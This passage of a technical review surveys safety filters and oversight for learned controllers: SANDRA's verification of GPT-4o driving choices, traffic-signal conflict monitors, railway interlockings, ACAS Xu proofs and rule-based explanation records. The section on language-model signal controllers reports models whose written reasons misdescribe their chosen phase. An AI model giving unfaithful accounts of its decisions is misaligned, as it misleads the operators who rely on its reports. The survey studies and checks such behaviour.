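In one German city scene, the car was approaching traffic lights at 7.7 m/s, and the researchers had included the instruction "drive faster". GPT-4o ranked accelerating into the right-hand lane first and moving into it at a steady speed second. Either action would have made the car collide with another vehicle at its predicted position. The third choice, slowing down in the same lane, avoided a collision but could not satisfy the added traffic rules. The car was going too fast to keep a safe distance, in case the vehicle ahead stopped suddenly, without breaking the rule against abrupt braking. It made an emergency stop, which SANDRA treats as a valid reason to brake.

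Lin and colleagues then ran the system in a motorway simulator, using the same language model, and compared it with DiLu, a language-model planner without formal verification. They tested two kinds of prediction. One used only the most likely movement of each vehicle, and the other used every possible movement. The results for the denser of two four-lane settings, over 30 runs for each version, were:

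| System | Runs without a collision | Steps (of 30) with no collision or rule violation | Average distance in completed runs | Steps with a fail-safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 8.0 | 95 m | – |
| SANDRA, most likely movements | 73.3% | 10.9 | 94 m | 6.8% |
| The same with traffic rules | 96.7% | 19.9 | 68 m | 25.0% |
| SANDRA, all possible movements | 100% | 14.1 | 89 m | 7.4% |
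| The same with traffic rules | 100% | 20.9 | 70 m | 26.9% |

Predicting all possible movements prevented every collision in all three settings. Predicting only the likely movements still allowed some collisions. In the lighter four-lane traffic, the version that did this without traffic rules completed 83.3 per cent of runs without a collision, against 93.3 per cent for DiLu. The difference is three runs and may be due to chance, but it shows that a filter with poor predictions offers little protection.

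Even the best version broke a rule in about nine of the 30 steps. Lin and colleagues attribute many of the emergency actions to the simulator, which usually started the car too close to the vehicle in front.

The filter's verification took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer and a much smaller model took 0.67. Checking all 12 combinations of speed and lane without a language model was faster than waiting for its answer. The language model's contribution is therefore its ranking of the actions, which matters when several are safe but only one makes sense.

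### What companies run beside their learned planners

Waymo, NVIDIA and Mobileye all say that they combine learned planning with separate checks, though the checks differ in how separate they are.

Waymo describes its validation layer as independent and calls it a "hard backstop". But in an earlier account of its architecture, Waymo wrote that the foundation model that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them. Validation also uses the model's lists of objects and road elements. Sharing these outputs saves computing power, but an error in them can cause mistakes in both the planner and the check at the same time. Waymo doesn't report in either account how many trajectories the layer rejects, or how many it rejects wrongly.

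NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software duplicates more of the system. It runs an end-to-end stack, which includes the driving VLA Alpamayo, alongside a classical stack with its own safety-certified perception and planning. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, the end-to-end stack does the core driving and the classical stack adds redundancy and guardrails, according to NVIDIA. A second perception system could detect a pedestrian that the first one missed. It could also report one that isn't there, so the arbitration layer that NVIDIA's Matt Cragun described has to choose which stack's output to use. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* says that Alpamayo has "independent safety checks" but doesn't explain how they work.

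Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate models for sensing, planning and acting, with RSS providing safety principles that "don't need to be learned". Mobileye has published the RSS formulas, so outsiders can examine the assumptions behind them. General Motors has a similar design, also called *Compound AI*, in which guardrails check trajectories directly against physics, drivable space and safety margins. These guardrails can use the same perception outputs as the planner.

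Other developers, most famously Tesla, rely mainly on one learned model. Mobileye, which like Waymo sells an alternative to such systems, criticises them for treating autonomy as one massive learning task. Many systems labelled "end-to-end" do have a filter, so the label alone doesn't show whether a car has one.

There is a reasonable case for the single model. Engineers who write a filter by hand face the same problem that led Tesla to abandon hand-written planning, because they have to define when crossing a line is "necessary". If they get this wrong, the filter can block a good decision by the network. Without a filter, however, a developer has to show through testing alone that the network will not make a dangerous decision. The most defensible compromise is probably to use the filter only for constraints that engineers can define well, such as braking distances, and to leave the finer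 judgements to the planner.

### Objects the filter doesn't know about

The filter's guarantee covers only the objects that perception reports. Pek and colleagues used a planner that did not account for other traffic, but their filter still had the other road users' positions. Without them, the filter would have approved a trajectory straight through a pedestrian. SANDRA's simulator supplied the positions of the surrounding vehicles, so the collision-free runs do not show how the system would perform if perception missed a vehicle.

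Compliance with traffic law depends on perception in the same way. If the planner proposes to cross a solid line because perception misread it as broken, a filter that uses the same reading will approve the illegal crossing. A filter that has to guarantee compliance must also allow for smaller errors. If the measured position of the line can be wrong by 0.2 metres, the filter must keep the car at least that far from where the line appears to be.

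Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues respond by using at least two independent sensing systems. If each system makes a dangerous error about once in 30,000 hours and the errors are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers can measure the individual error rates with a realistic amount of data. But if 1 per cent of the errors had a common cause, such as heavy spray that blinds both systems, simultaneous failures would be about 300 times more frequent.

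Another precaution is to monitor the learned components. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) lists earlier monitors that detect inputs unlike the training data or predict that a component is about to fail. Such a warning could make the car slow down before perception misses anything, although the monitor may also miss the unfamiliar case. The paper's own monitor compares a driving VLA's stated reasons with its trajectory.

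A filter can handle hidden objects more rigorously because it tracks which areas the sensors cannot see. It can assume that an oncoming car is travelling at the speed limit just beyond the visible stretch of road. In the earlier example, with 150 metres of visibility, that imaginary car would still be 66 metres away after 6 seconds, and the passing car would be back in its lane at 50 metres. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, the imaginary car could be only 16 metres away by then, so the filter would make the car wait. The fourth RSS rule, on limited visibility, could thus prevent an unlawful pass on a foggy bend that never occurred in training.

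### Drivers who don't behave as assumed

Even with perfect perception, the filter has to make assumptions about how other people will behave. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway with vehicles on every side. The car cannot ensure that none of them will hit it, and it could avoid such situations only by staying parked. RSS and legal safety therefore guarantee only that the car will not cause an accident.

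That promise does not rule out crashes caused by other drivers. If an oncoming driver speeds up illegally while the automated car is passing the truck, the cars can still crash, even though the automated car may not be at fault. To reduce this risk, RSS's third rule requires the car to yield to a driver who ignores its right of way, and its fifth requires the car to avoid a crash whoever caused the danger. A filter could also stop assuming lawful behaviour from any driver already seen breaking a rule. These measures help only if the car still has time and space to react.

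Another answer is to assume less, but in the passing example, dropping the assumption that the oncoming driver would keep to the speed limit increased the clear road needed by 54 metres. Critics of filters therefore worry about overcautious braking, and SANDRA's results partly support this concern. Adding the traffic rules to the version that considered all possible movements shortened the average distance travelled by 16 to 25 per cent. Without those rules, that version travelled nearly as far as DiLu in the lightest traffic, but it often braked unnecessarily to maintain larger gaps. An unexpected stop can also confuse the driver behind.

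The evidence from Munich is more favourable. TUM reported no loss of driving performance in its simulations, and the fail-safe planning study found that its vehicle was not overly conservative in dense city traffic. These tests did not include SANDRA's three rules in the same form, so the results don't conflict. Preventing collisions seems to slow the vehicle only a little, while enforcing a fixed following distance slows it more when other vehicles don't keep that distance. Lin and colleagues suggest relaxing the rules or repairing trajectories to reduce emergency braking. The required following distance also depends on the exact formula. SANDRA's formula leaves out any acceleration during the reaction time, so with the values used earlier for RSS it would give 35 metres instead of 40.4.

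### Places without a safe fallback

Stopping is the usual fallback, but it can leave a car on a level crossing, in a tunnel, beside the truck in the oncoming lane or in the middle of an intersection, where some Waymo cars stopped during the San Francisco power cut. Lin and colleagues explain that a fallback can also fail when the car already has no safe action left. In the dense setting, the version of SANDRA that combined likely movements with traffic rules still crashed in 3.3 per cent of runs.

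The main reply is that the filter should keep the car from entering such places without a way out. It can stop the car from entering a level crossing until there is room on the far side. When the car is passing the truck, the filter can let it pull out only if it can drop back behind the truck, and let it draw level only if it can finish the pass whatever the oncoming traffic lawfully does. The car then never needs to stop in the oncoming lane, as long as the truck stays where it is and nobody steps out in front of the car.

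This makes the filter depend even more on its predictions, because they have to cover the whole manoeuvre. A filter that predicts three seconds ahead cannot approve a six-second pass unless it can also verify a safe way out after those three seconds. It could instead keep the car behind the truck, where the car will not cause a collision while it waits. The safety checks would not get the car moving again, so the planner or a remote operator would have to find another way past.

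## Learned control of traffic signals, trains and aircraft under fixed safety rules

A safety filter for driving has to check each new trajectory as it arrives. At a junction with traffic lights, engineers can do most of this checking on paper before the lights enter service, because the controller has only a few possible actions. Railway control allows the same approach, and aircraft collision avoidance allows part of it. A learned model can then choose among the approved actions without safety depending on its choice.

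### What a signal controller may never do

Consider a junction of two roads where drivers keep right and left turns have their own green arrows. Leaving out right turns, each of the four approaches has one movement straight ahead and one to the left. That makes eight movements and 28 pairs, of which only eight can safely have a green light together. Four of the eight are on the east–west road:

| Movement | Can share a green with |
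|---|---|
| Eastbound straight | Westbound straight, eastbound left |
| Westbound straight | Eastbound straight, westbound left |
| Eastbound left | Westbound left, eastbound straight |
| Westbound left | Eastbound left, westbound straight |

The north–south road has the same pattern, and every movement on one road conflicts with every movement on the other. Engineers store these conflicts in a table in the controller, with further entries for pedestrian crossings.

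The controller must also keep to minimum times. A minimum green gives queued drivers time to start moving and pedestrians time to cross. The yellow light then warns drivers, and an all-red interval lets the last vehicles leave the junction before the next green.

The yellow time follows from how drivers stop. A driver who travels at speed v, takes t seconds to react and brakes at a rate a needs a distance of vt + v²/2a. Dividing by v gives the time the car would take to cover that distance without braking:

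yellow time = t + v / 2a

For a reaction time of 1 second, a speed of 15.6 m/s (56 km/h) and braking at 3.05 m/s² on level ground, the yellow should last 1 s + 15.6 / (2 × 3.05) = 3.6 s. The stopping distance is about 55 metres. Drivers farther away than that can stop, and closer drivers will reach the line before the light turns red. If the yellow lasted only 3 seconds, a car would cover 47 metres, so a driver between 47 and 55 metres from the line could neither stop comfortably nor arrive before the red. Downhill approaches need a longer yellow because cars take longer to stop. The all-red interval should last another 1.6 seconds so that a car 5 metres long can clear a junction 20 metres wide.

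Researchers who test learned controllers often use the same yellow and all-red times everywhere. *ProcessLight* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) and *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which both use language models to choose phases, simulate a 3-second yellow and a 2-second all-red. By the formula above, a 3-second yellow suits speeds up to about 44 km/h, so a city would have to lengthen it on faster roads.

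### Keeping a learned controller to the permitted phases

The learned model usually selects a phase from a fixed list. Zou and colleagues' model has four phases, one for going straight and one for turning left on each of two roads. Conventional software then times the green, yellow and all-red. Some designs restrict the model further. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), the phases come in a fixed order and the model sets only how long each green lasts. Another controller, EcoLight, can only keep the current phase or switch to the next.

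A language model can recommend signal changes that break safety rules, so its output needs to be checked before it reaches the lights. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) describes a filter that does this. If the model recommends extending a green light past the maximum, the filter cuts the extension to the longest allowed time. It also excludes phases that would endanger pedestrians or block an emergency vehicle.

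None of this protects against a damaged cable or a faulty switch, which can light two conflicting greens whatever phase the controller selected. Signal cabinets in North America therefore contain a conflict monitor, a separate device with its own copy of the permitted pairs of greens. It measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps instead of relying on the controller's commands. If conflicting greens persist for about half a second, it disconnects the controller and switches the junction to flashing lights, normally until a technician resets it. Conflict monitors can also detect a missing red light or a yellow that is too short.

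Suppose a learned controller selects the east–west phase and a short circuit also lights the north–south green. The controller's own log would show a permitted phase, and only the monitor, which checks for conflicting greens, would detect the fault. But the monitor would not detect a fault if the controller kept a side road on red for ten minutes, because no greens would conflict. Preventing such a long wait requires another rule, such as a maximum waiting time.

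### Results from simulations and from streets

Most of the published gains come from simulation. Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control*, simulated a road in Coral Gables, Florida, and cut delay by 4.9 to 19.9 per cent compared with actuated control, which extends a green while vehicles keep arriving. The US Department of Transportation's summary *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026) reports that total time fell by up to 19 per cent compared with the city's signal plan.

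MaxPressure is a hand-written rule, short enough to fit in one line of code, that gives the green to the phase with the greatest imbalance between arriving and departing traffic. In tests on traffic from Jinan, China, language models did better than MaxPressure, but only by between 1 and 5 per cent. On one set of simulated Jinan traffic, Zou and colleagues' model had an average travel time of 270 seconds, against 274 for MaxPressure. Zhao and colleagues also tested both on Jinan traffic and got 300 seconds for Zou's model, 305 for MaxPressure and 289 for their own model.

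Learned controllers can also perform badly in conditions they were not trained on. In *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) moved three of them from a simulated Manhattan to a simulated Los Angeles, and average travel times rose by about 52, 21 and 2 per cent. Two other controllers could not run in Los Angeles because they required a different set of signal phases.

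Short detector range causes similar problems. *Sim2Signal* (2026) tested a learned controller on a network named after Tempe, in an environment the benchmark labels "real". Average travel time was 164 seconds when detectors covered 100 metres of road, 245 seconds with 20 metres and 340 seconds with 10 metres. With a fixed timetable it was 198 seconds. Training the controller on deliberately varied simulations almost removed the problem. A conflict monitor would not have detected a fault in any of these cases.

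Few studies of learned signal control report results from real streets. Zou and colleagues report a six-week trial at ten junctions in a large Chinese city, where their model and human operators ran the signals in alternate weeks. During weekday evening peaks, the average queue was 31.3 with the model and 34.5 with the operators, a reduction of 9.3 per cent. The longest queue was 4.4 per cent shorter with the model, and daily staff time fell from over two hours to over half an hour.

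The researchers judged direct online control by a language model infeasible because of regulatory and safety requirements, so people oversee its work. For routine traffic, another model forecasts the next day's flow, the language model drafts a timing plan from the forecast, and experts at the traffic authority approve it. The language model makes immediate adjustments only during incidents, under supervision. The trial therefore shows that the language model drafts good plans for people to check, but it did not test the model running junctions alone.

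The other street result comes from a busy junction in California, where a controller that went live in August 2025 cut the time people spent in traffic by about 30 per cent, according to US DOT's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026). The controller tracks cars, bicycles, buses and pedestrians, runs up to ten simulations a second, and picks the best timing from a set of allowable signal plans. The summary describes it as "AI-based" but doesn't specify whether it learned its policy. A comparison at a single junction also can't separate the controller's effect from other changes in traffic.

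### How closely explanations matched the signal controllers

An explanation matches best when it is the controller. Liao, Mei and Zhang (2025), in *SymLight*, had a program search for a short formula that scores each movement through a junction. The controller adds up the scores of the movements in each phase and gives the green to the phase with the highest total. One formula found for a junction in Hangzhou was

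priority = L × D²

where L measures how full the incoming lane is, and D is the number of vehicles close enough to get through on one green, as a share of all vehicles at the junction. A lane with L = 0.3 and D = 0.4 scores 0.048. A fuller lane whose vehicles are mostly farther back, with L = 0.5 and D = 0.2, scores 0.02 and has to wait.

An engineer can find a weakness in this formula just by reading it. It leaves out waiting time, so the signal could always favor a busy main road over a single car on a side road. In a neural network, the same flaw might go unnoticed until someone complained. The short formulas also performed no worse than networks. In simulations of that junction, the average travel time was 90 seconds with Liao and colleagues' method, compared with 103 seconds for the best neural controller they tested and 121 seconds for MaxPressure.

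*EvoSignal* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. The model writes a control program in advance, and the program picks the signal phases without calling the model again.

Xie and colleagues look for a formula that imitates a trained network. They measure fidelity as the share of recorded decisions in which the formula and the network choose the same phase. This measure has two weaknesses as evidence about the network. It uses the same recordings used to tune the formula, so it may overstate agreement on new traffic. It also counts every decision equally, so a formula could match the network in all the easy cases and differ whenever two queues compete.

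A city that installs the formula in place of the network no longer needs the two to agree, because the formula now controls the signals. But engineers would have to read all of it, including the corrections. Xie and colleagues add a separate correction for each phase at each junction, after their program has checked the formula for consistency with traffic principles. If the formula gives one phase 0.5 and another 0.4, and the correction adds 0.2 to the second, the second phase gets the green even though the readable formula scores the first higher.

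Other methods let the network make the decisions and use separate tools to explain them. *MARLens* (2024) trains decision trees, which are sequences of simple tests, to reproduce a network's outputs, and uses an attribution method called SHAP to estimate how much each input contributed to a choice. Engineers can use these to see that a controller relies on a particular queue. In *SPOTting the Future*, Gozlan and Goldman (2026) object that attributions cover a single moment and miss later consequences, such as when a green light clears one queue but causes a worse one two steps later.

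Their alternative samples the controller's possible choices many times, simulates what follows each one and repeats the process to build a tree of possible futures. An operator can then compare the most likely future with the second most likely. With enough samples, the most frequent choice in the tree is certain to be the one the controller gives the highest probability, provided there is a single such choice. If the controller gives four phases nearly equal probabilities, the most frequent choice in the tree will be the wrong one about three times in four. The simulated futures are also only as accurate as the simulator's traffic model.

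### Reasons written by language models

Language models can give a reason for every phase they choose, but the way they learn to do so calls for caution. According to Zou and colleagues, an earlier system called LLMLight learned from phases chosen by a conventional learned controller and from explanations of those choices that GPT-4 wrote afterwards. Zhao and colleagues prepare their first training examples similarly, using a simulation to find the best phase and then a large language model to write reasoning that leads to it.

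Zou and colleagues left reasoning out of their 3,000 expert examples, which contain only the correct phase. The first stage of training rewards the model for choosing that phase and using the right format, whether or not its reasoning is true. In one published sample, the model justifies a phase by the number of students waiting to cross and calls it a pedestrian crossing, although the researchers define that phase as a green for north–south through traffic. Pedestrians may well cross alongside that traffic, but the text still misdescribes the action. *OracleTSC* (2026) shows a worse example, in which a model that had not yet been fine-tuned contradicted itself and misread the abbreviations for several phases.

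Zhao and colleagues went furthest in checking the reasons. Their model must state its reasoning as claims that a program can check against the detector data, for instance that the queue on the east–west road is longer than the one on the north–south road. The model loses reward for a false claim even if it chooses the right signal phase. To test the method, they reversed correct claims in reasoning for 100 traffic states and also replaced correct final choices with poor ones. Training on outcomes alone would have pushed 22 per cent of the reasoning steps in the wrong direction. Their method got every step right, but the test favoured it because the program is designed to detect claims that contradict the data.

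True claims can still be irrelevant to the choice, so Zhao and colleagues also ran a counterfactual test. They deleted one reasoning step at a time and measured how much the probabilities of the phases changed. The steps that mattered most were usually about the main advantage of the best phase, such as its effect on congestion downstream. This test is better evidence of faithfulness than a plausible explanation alone. However, the researchers scaled the effects to add up to one for each decision, so a text whose steps all had almost no influence could still appear to contain one very important step.

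### Railways: the dispatcher asks and the interlocking decides

Railways have separated efficiency from safety for much longer. A dispatcher or dispatching program requests a route for a train. The interlocking, a separate system of safety logic, grants the request and turns the signal green only if the track sections on the route are clear, the points (movable rails that direct a train) are locked in position, and no conflicting route is active. It keeps the points locked until the train has passed.

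When trains at two platforms need the same set of points to reach the main line, the interlocking rejects the second train's request if the first already has its route. Because it does this whether the request came from a person, a timetable program or a neural network, nobody has to prove that a learned dispatcher never requests an unsafe route.

A learned dispatcher can still badly disrupt the timetable by putting a freight train ahead of an express, or by sending trains into positions from which one has to reverse. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, explain that dispatchers reschedule trains by changing their speed, path or platform, often within minutes, and that one local change can spread delays across a network.

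*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, describes two ways to divide train dispatching between people and software. In a highly automated system, the software detects a problem, decides and acts, while supervisors adjust settings such as priorities and delay thresholds. In joint decision-making, the dispatcher and the software propose and check each other's plans. The paper reports that Swiss Federal Railways already has a system that offers dispatchers routing options, and that German Railway has an automatic dispatching assistant. Researchers are testing reinforcement learning for rescheduling trains in a simulator called Flatland.

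Current proposals for explaining such advice focus on comparing options. Leyli-abadi and colleagues point to a tool that gives power-grid operators evidence for and against several options, so that they do not simply accept or reject one recommendation. A similar tool could show a dispatcher that holding a regional train for three minutes saves an express eight minutes but makes 40 passengers miss a connection. In the framework, the software also alerts dispatchers to patterns in their own decisions, including biases. These are designs, and the researchers' worked case is a power grid. Mussi and colleagues acknowledge that real examples of people and AI learning from each other in this way are still limited.

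### Aircraft: checking a compressed table

ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems that tell a pilot or a drone how to manoeuvre when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers modelled encounters as sequences of uncertain movements and calculated in advance the expected penalty for each possible instruction in each situation. The aircraft's computer looks up the situation in the resulting tables and selects the instruction with the lowest expected penalty.

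The tables are very large. The one that researchers at Stanford University used for ACAS Xu, the version for drones, took up more than 2 gigabytes. They trained 45 small neural networks to approximate it, which together need only a few megabytes. There is one network for each combination of five previous instructions and nine time intervals until the aircraft would be at the same height. Each network takes five inputs, such as distance, angle and speed, and scores five instructions: no action, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The training penalised errors more heavily when they could change which instruction scored best.

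A small error in a score can still change an instruction, and no one can test every combination of distances and angles. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford therefore built Reluplex, a solver that can prove statements about whole ranges of inputs. Each of the 300 hidden units in a network outputs either zero or its input unchanged, so the network is made up of linear functions that each apply to part of the input range. The solver looks for an input that breaks a stated property, dividing the problem into cases only when necessary. If it finds no such input after covering every case, the property holds.

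For example, the team proved that most of the networks never advise "no action" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed. The solver also found an input for which one network neither continued a weak left turn nor gave the all-clear, the only two correct responses. Such a proof applies only to the stated property and range, so it does not cover a faulty distance measurement or a situation for which nobody wrote a property.

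Lercher and colleagues note that ACAS X handles encounters with several aircraft by evaluating the aircraft in pairs and combining the results with heuristics. A proof about one intruder therefore doesn't automatically hold for two.

A pilot has only seconds to follow a collision-avoidance instruction, so explanations of it mostly serve engineers and investigators. Air traffic controllers work minutes ahead and can weigh advice, and they carry final responsibility for safety, as Leyli-abadi and colleagues point out. In MAHALO, a European research project that ended in 2022, controllers handled simulated traffic with automated advice on resolving conflicts. The screen showed either the suggested course alone or the course with a diagram of which headings and speeds would lead to a conflict, with or without explanatory text.

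Controllers can use such a diagram to check for themselves that the suggested course is free of conflicts, but it does not show why the software chose that course over other safe ones.

### Why the same approach does not work on an open road

Engineers can list all 28 pairs of movements at a simple junction, and all the routes through a station, and decide in advance which may occur together. ACAS Xu has only five instructions, but none is safe in every encounter. Its engineers have to check each instruction against ranges of distances, angles and speeds, so they need a solver as well as a list.

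A car has no such short list. It can pass the stopped truck along countless paths and at many speeds, and a pass that is safe now may be fatal four seconds later because an oncoming car has appeared, so no table drawn up in advance could mark "cross the solid line" as permitted or forbidden. A run-time filter has to decide from the current scene, using predictions about people the vehicle does not control.

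The signal controller's list is short partly because drivers have to handle this problem. An east–west green is safe only if north–south drivers stop at their red light. Railways can enforce the same kind of rule with equipment that brakes a train if it passes a red signal, but most road junctions depend on drivers to obey the lights and to look before they enter. An ADS is one of those drivers, so even with a green light it has to check whether another car is about to run a red light.

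## Explaining a decision from the record of rules applied

A passenger or police officer who sees an automated car cross a solid line to pass a stopped truck may ask why it did so. If the planner compared several trajectories against formal rules, it has already calculated which rules applied, how well each trajectory satisfied them, and which comparison decided the choice. Those results provide most of the answer, and engineers only need to make the planner save them.

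### A record for the stopped truck

Suppose the planner applies three rules in strict order. The car must stay at least 1 metre from other vehicles, must not cross the solid line unless its lane is blocked and the oncoming lane is clear, and should make progress. The record starts with what the system took to be true:

| Fact | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Centre line | Solid | Map and camera |
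| Truck | Stationary for 40 s, not in a queue | Lidar and camera |
| Spare oncoming road at four moments of the pass | 45, 35, 25 and 15 m | Radar and prediction |

The planner compared three trajectories. The car could cross the line by 0.4 metres, as in the earlier worked example, and pass the truck at a distance of 1.2 metres. It could squeeze past, staying 0.1 metres inside the line and 0.7 metres from the truck. It could also wait.

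| Option | 1. Clearance | 2. Line rule (robustness) | 3. Progress lost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the line | 0.2 m to spare | 0.3 | 0 m | Chosen |
| Squeeze past | 0.3 m short | 0.3 | 0 m | Rejected on clearance |
| Wait | 4 m to spare | 0.6 | 60 m | Rejected on progress |

Only violations count when the planner compares options, so the extra clearance from waiting earns nothing.

The answer to "Why did it cross?" can be a contrastive explanation, which compares the decision with a particular alternative. The car crossed rather than squeezing past because squeezing past would have broken the clearance rule, which ranks highest. It crossed rather than waiting because both options satisfied the two rules ranked above progress, and crossing made more progress. The police officer may instead want to know why the car was allowed to cross at all, which was because of the exception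 for a blocked lane.

A program finds out what would have made the car wait by changing a fact and recalculating. If the truck had been at the back of a queue, "blocked" would have been false, the robustness of crossing would have fallen to −0.4, and the car would have waited. The car would also have waited if the oncoming car had been more than 25 metres closer, or if the rule had not included the exception.

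Recalculating the table isn't always enough, because it contains only the options the planner considered. If the required clearance had been 1.3 metres, crossing by 0.4 metres would have left the car 0.1 metres short, and waiting would have been the best of the three options. But the planner might then have found a fourth option, crossing by 0.5 metres, so a reliable answer requires running the planner again.

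### Tracing a robustness value to its source

A program can trace the robustness of crossing, 0.3, back through the formula to the clause that determined it. "Always" takes the minimum over time, which occurs at the fourth moment. There, "or" takes the larger of the scaled distance to the line (0.2) and the value of the exception (0.3), so the result comes from the exception. Within the exception, "and" takes the smaller of "blocked" (100) and "clear" (0.3). The 0.3 therefore comes from "clear" at the fourth moment, when there were 15 metres of oncoming road to spare.

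The oncoming car changes the decision only if it is close enough to use up the 25 metres to spare at the third moment, when the car is over the line. An oncoming car 16 metres closer would not have made the car wait, because by the fourth moment the car is back on its own side and no longer needs the exception. Tracing finds where the margin was smallest, which may not be where a changed fact would have reversed the decision.

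Tracing is more directly useful after a violation. Without the exception, the robustness of −0.4 comes from the distance to the line at the third moment, and the car would have had to be somewhere else at that moment to obey the rule.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) calls the moment that sets the value the "critical time point". In one example, a simulated car must keep its speed at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. The critical time point was the 20-second mark both in a run that barely obeyed the limit and in one that barely broke it. Giving a language model these time points, with the measurements taken at them, improved its search for inputs that would break a rule. This is some evidence that the critical time point helps with diagnosis, although the test used a language model and not an engineer.

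The 2022 paper *Trace Diagnostics for Signal-based Temporal Properties* describes software for engineers and gives the example of a rule that limits the size of spikes in a signal. If every spike breaks the rule, the software reports the size and time interval of the spike that came closest to satisfying it, so that engineers can inspect that part of the recording.

This kind of tracing depends on the minimum and maximum operations. Halder and colleagues explain that many planners replace them with averages or smooth approximations, which are easier to optimise. Every moment may then contribute to the value, so no single moment determines it. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues acknowledge that such measures would need a new definition of the critical time point.

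### Records that cite the law

In *Logic Programming for Developing an Interactive Explainable Naval Decision Support System*, El-Mihoub, Tholen and colleagues describe a prototype that keeps such a record for ships. It uses position and speed broadcasts from nearby ships to work out which of the international collision rules applies, and it saves each fact it verified along the way. A mariner can read a short summary that cites the rule, a longer explanation or the full list of facts, and can try out "what-if" changes.

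The correct rule to cite can depend on an angle that the law doesn't specify. Under Rule 14, two ships meeting head-on must both turn to starboard, while under Rule 15 only one of two crossing ships must give way. The missing angle is how far off the centreline another ship can be and still count as ahead. Navigators are trained to use 10 degrees on either side, and the designers of a standard set of 55 test scenarios used 5 degrees for head-on encounters. With no tolerance for measurement error, El-Mihoub and colleagues' program classified every encounter correctly only when they set the angle between 7.25 and 8.75 degrees.

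The wording of an explanation can also be wrong when the underlying facts are right. In one published sample, the program advises a ship to give way under Rule 15, which applies when the other ship is on its starboard side. The longer explanation puts the other ship on the port side. The list of facts gives the positions correctly, so the advice is correct despite the error in the sentence justifying it. Programmers write such sentences as templates, separately from the decision logic, and need to test them separately too. El-Mihoub and colleagues assessed the explanations only qualitatively.

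*DriveMCP* (Nadiri, Cina and Rad, 2026) attaches legal citations to advice for human drivers. A vision-language model reads road signs, and a parser turns its answers into facts, each with a confidence score and a source. A separate rules service then searches traffic codes and sign tables for the relevant country. It returns the passages it used, with document identifiers and the version of the rule collection. If passages conflict, statutes take priority over official sign tables, and sign tables over other guidance. The system also logs which services it called, its safety calculations and its final decision. If rain makes the legal speed limit unsafe, it gives the driver both the limit and a lower recommended speed.

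In simulated drives across a border, the full system had 0.2 traffic infractions per 10 kilometres, compared with 0.9 for the vision-language model alone. When the researchers removed only the search for legal passages, the rate returned to 0.9. The passages therefore affected the advice rather than being attached to it afterwards. But this is an average effect, and it doesn't show that each cited passage influenced the advice it accompanied. The researchers list no measure of whether the cited passage was the right one. Even a correct citation would not help much if the system had misread the sign. When 10 per cent of speed limits were misread, the infraction rate rose to 0.6.

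### Reasons outside the rules

A record can contain only the reasons that engineers have encoded. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts, 12 from academia and 6 from industry, what reasons should guide automated vehicles. They sorted the answers into 13 categories, including regulatory compliance, safety, fairness, efficiency, comfort, local customs, environmental responsibility and whether other road users would see the behaviour as courteous.

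The experts also considered a case much like the stopped truck. An automated vehicle is behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed, on a road with solid double yellow lines. The opposite lane is empty, and the passenger has an important meeting. Several experts said that the vehicle should overtake. The only one who said explicitly that it should stay behind the cyclist was also the only expert with a background in the legal aspects of automated vehicles. The group as a whole put safety first, while most treated compliance as less binding and were willing to trade it off against other goals.

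The record for the truck would omit some of the experts' reasons for overtaking. Experts said that a car following closely can make a cyclist uncomfortable, and that a long delay may frustrate passengers and the drivers behind. Safety was a reason both for and against overtaking, because overtaking is risky but so is disrupting traffic. If a planner scores only clearance, the line and progress, its log cannot give the cyclist's discomfort as a reason, however good the logging is. The sample is small, and the researchers found the first participants through their own professional networks, so the interviews are better evidence of which reasons exist than of how many people hold them.

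### Can people read formal rules?

Supporters of formal rules often describe them as readable, unlike the weights of a neural network. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic was interpretable, none of which had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

They then ran a test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and an STL specification limiting how one team could move. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some of those plans would lose, or no plan could meet it. Each person judged 30 cases and got 45 per cent right on average. Guessing evenly among the three answers would have scored about 33 per cent.

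Neither translating the symbols into indented English text nor drawing the specification as a decision tree significantly improved accuracy, although participants preferred the text. They tended to call specifications valid, so they often missed the ones that allowed a loss. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

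Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to help people by making them work through examples. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications in a similar game, this time choosing only between valid and invalid. One group drew example routes before answering, another also had software check those routes against the specification, and a control group just answered. Leaving out eight people who gave up, the results were:

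| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 min |
| Drew routes | 66% | 36 min |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 min |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. The overall accuracy of 65 per cent isn't a clear improvement on the earlier study either, since guessing would have produced 50 per cent.

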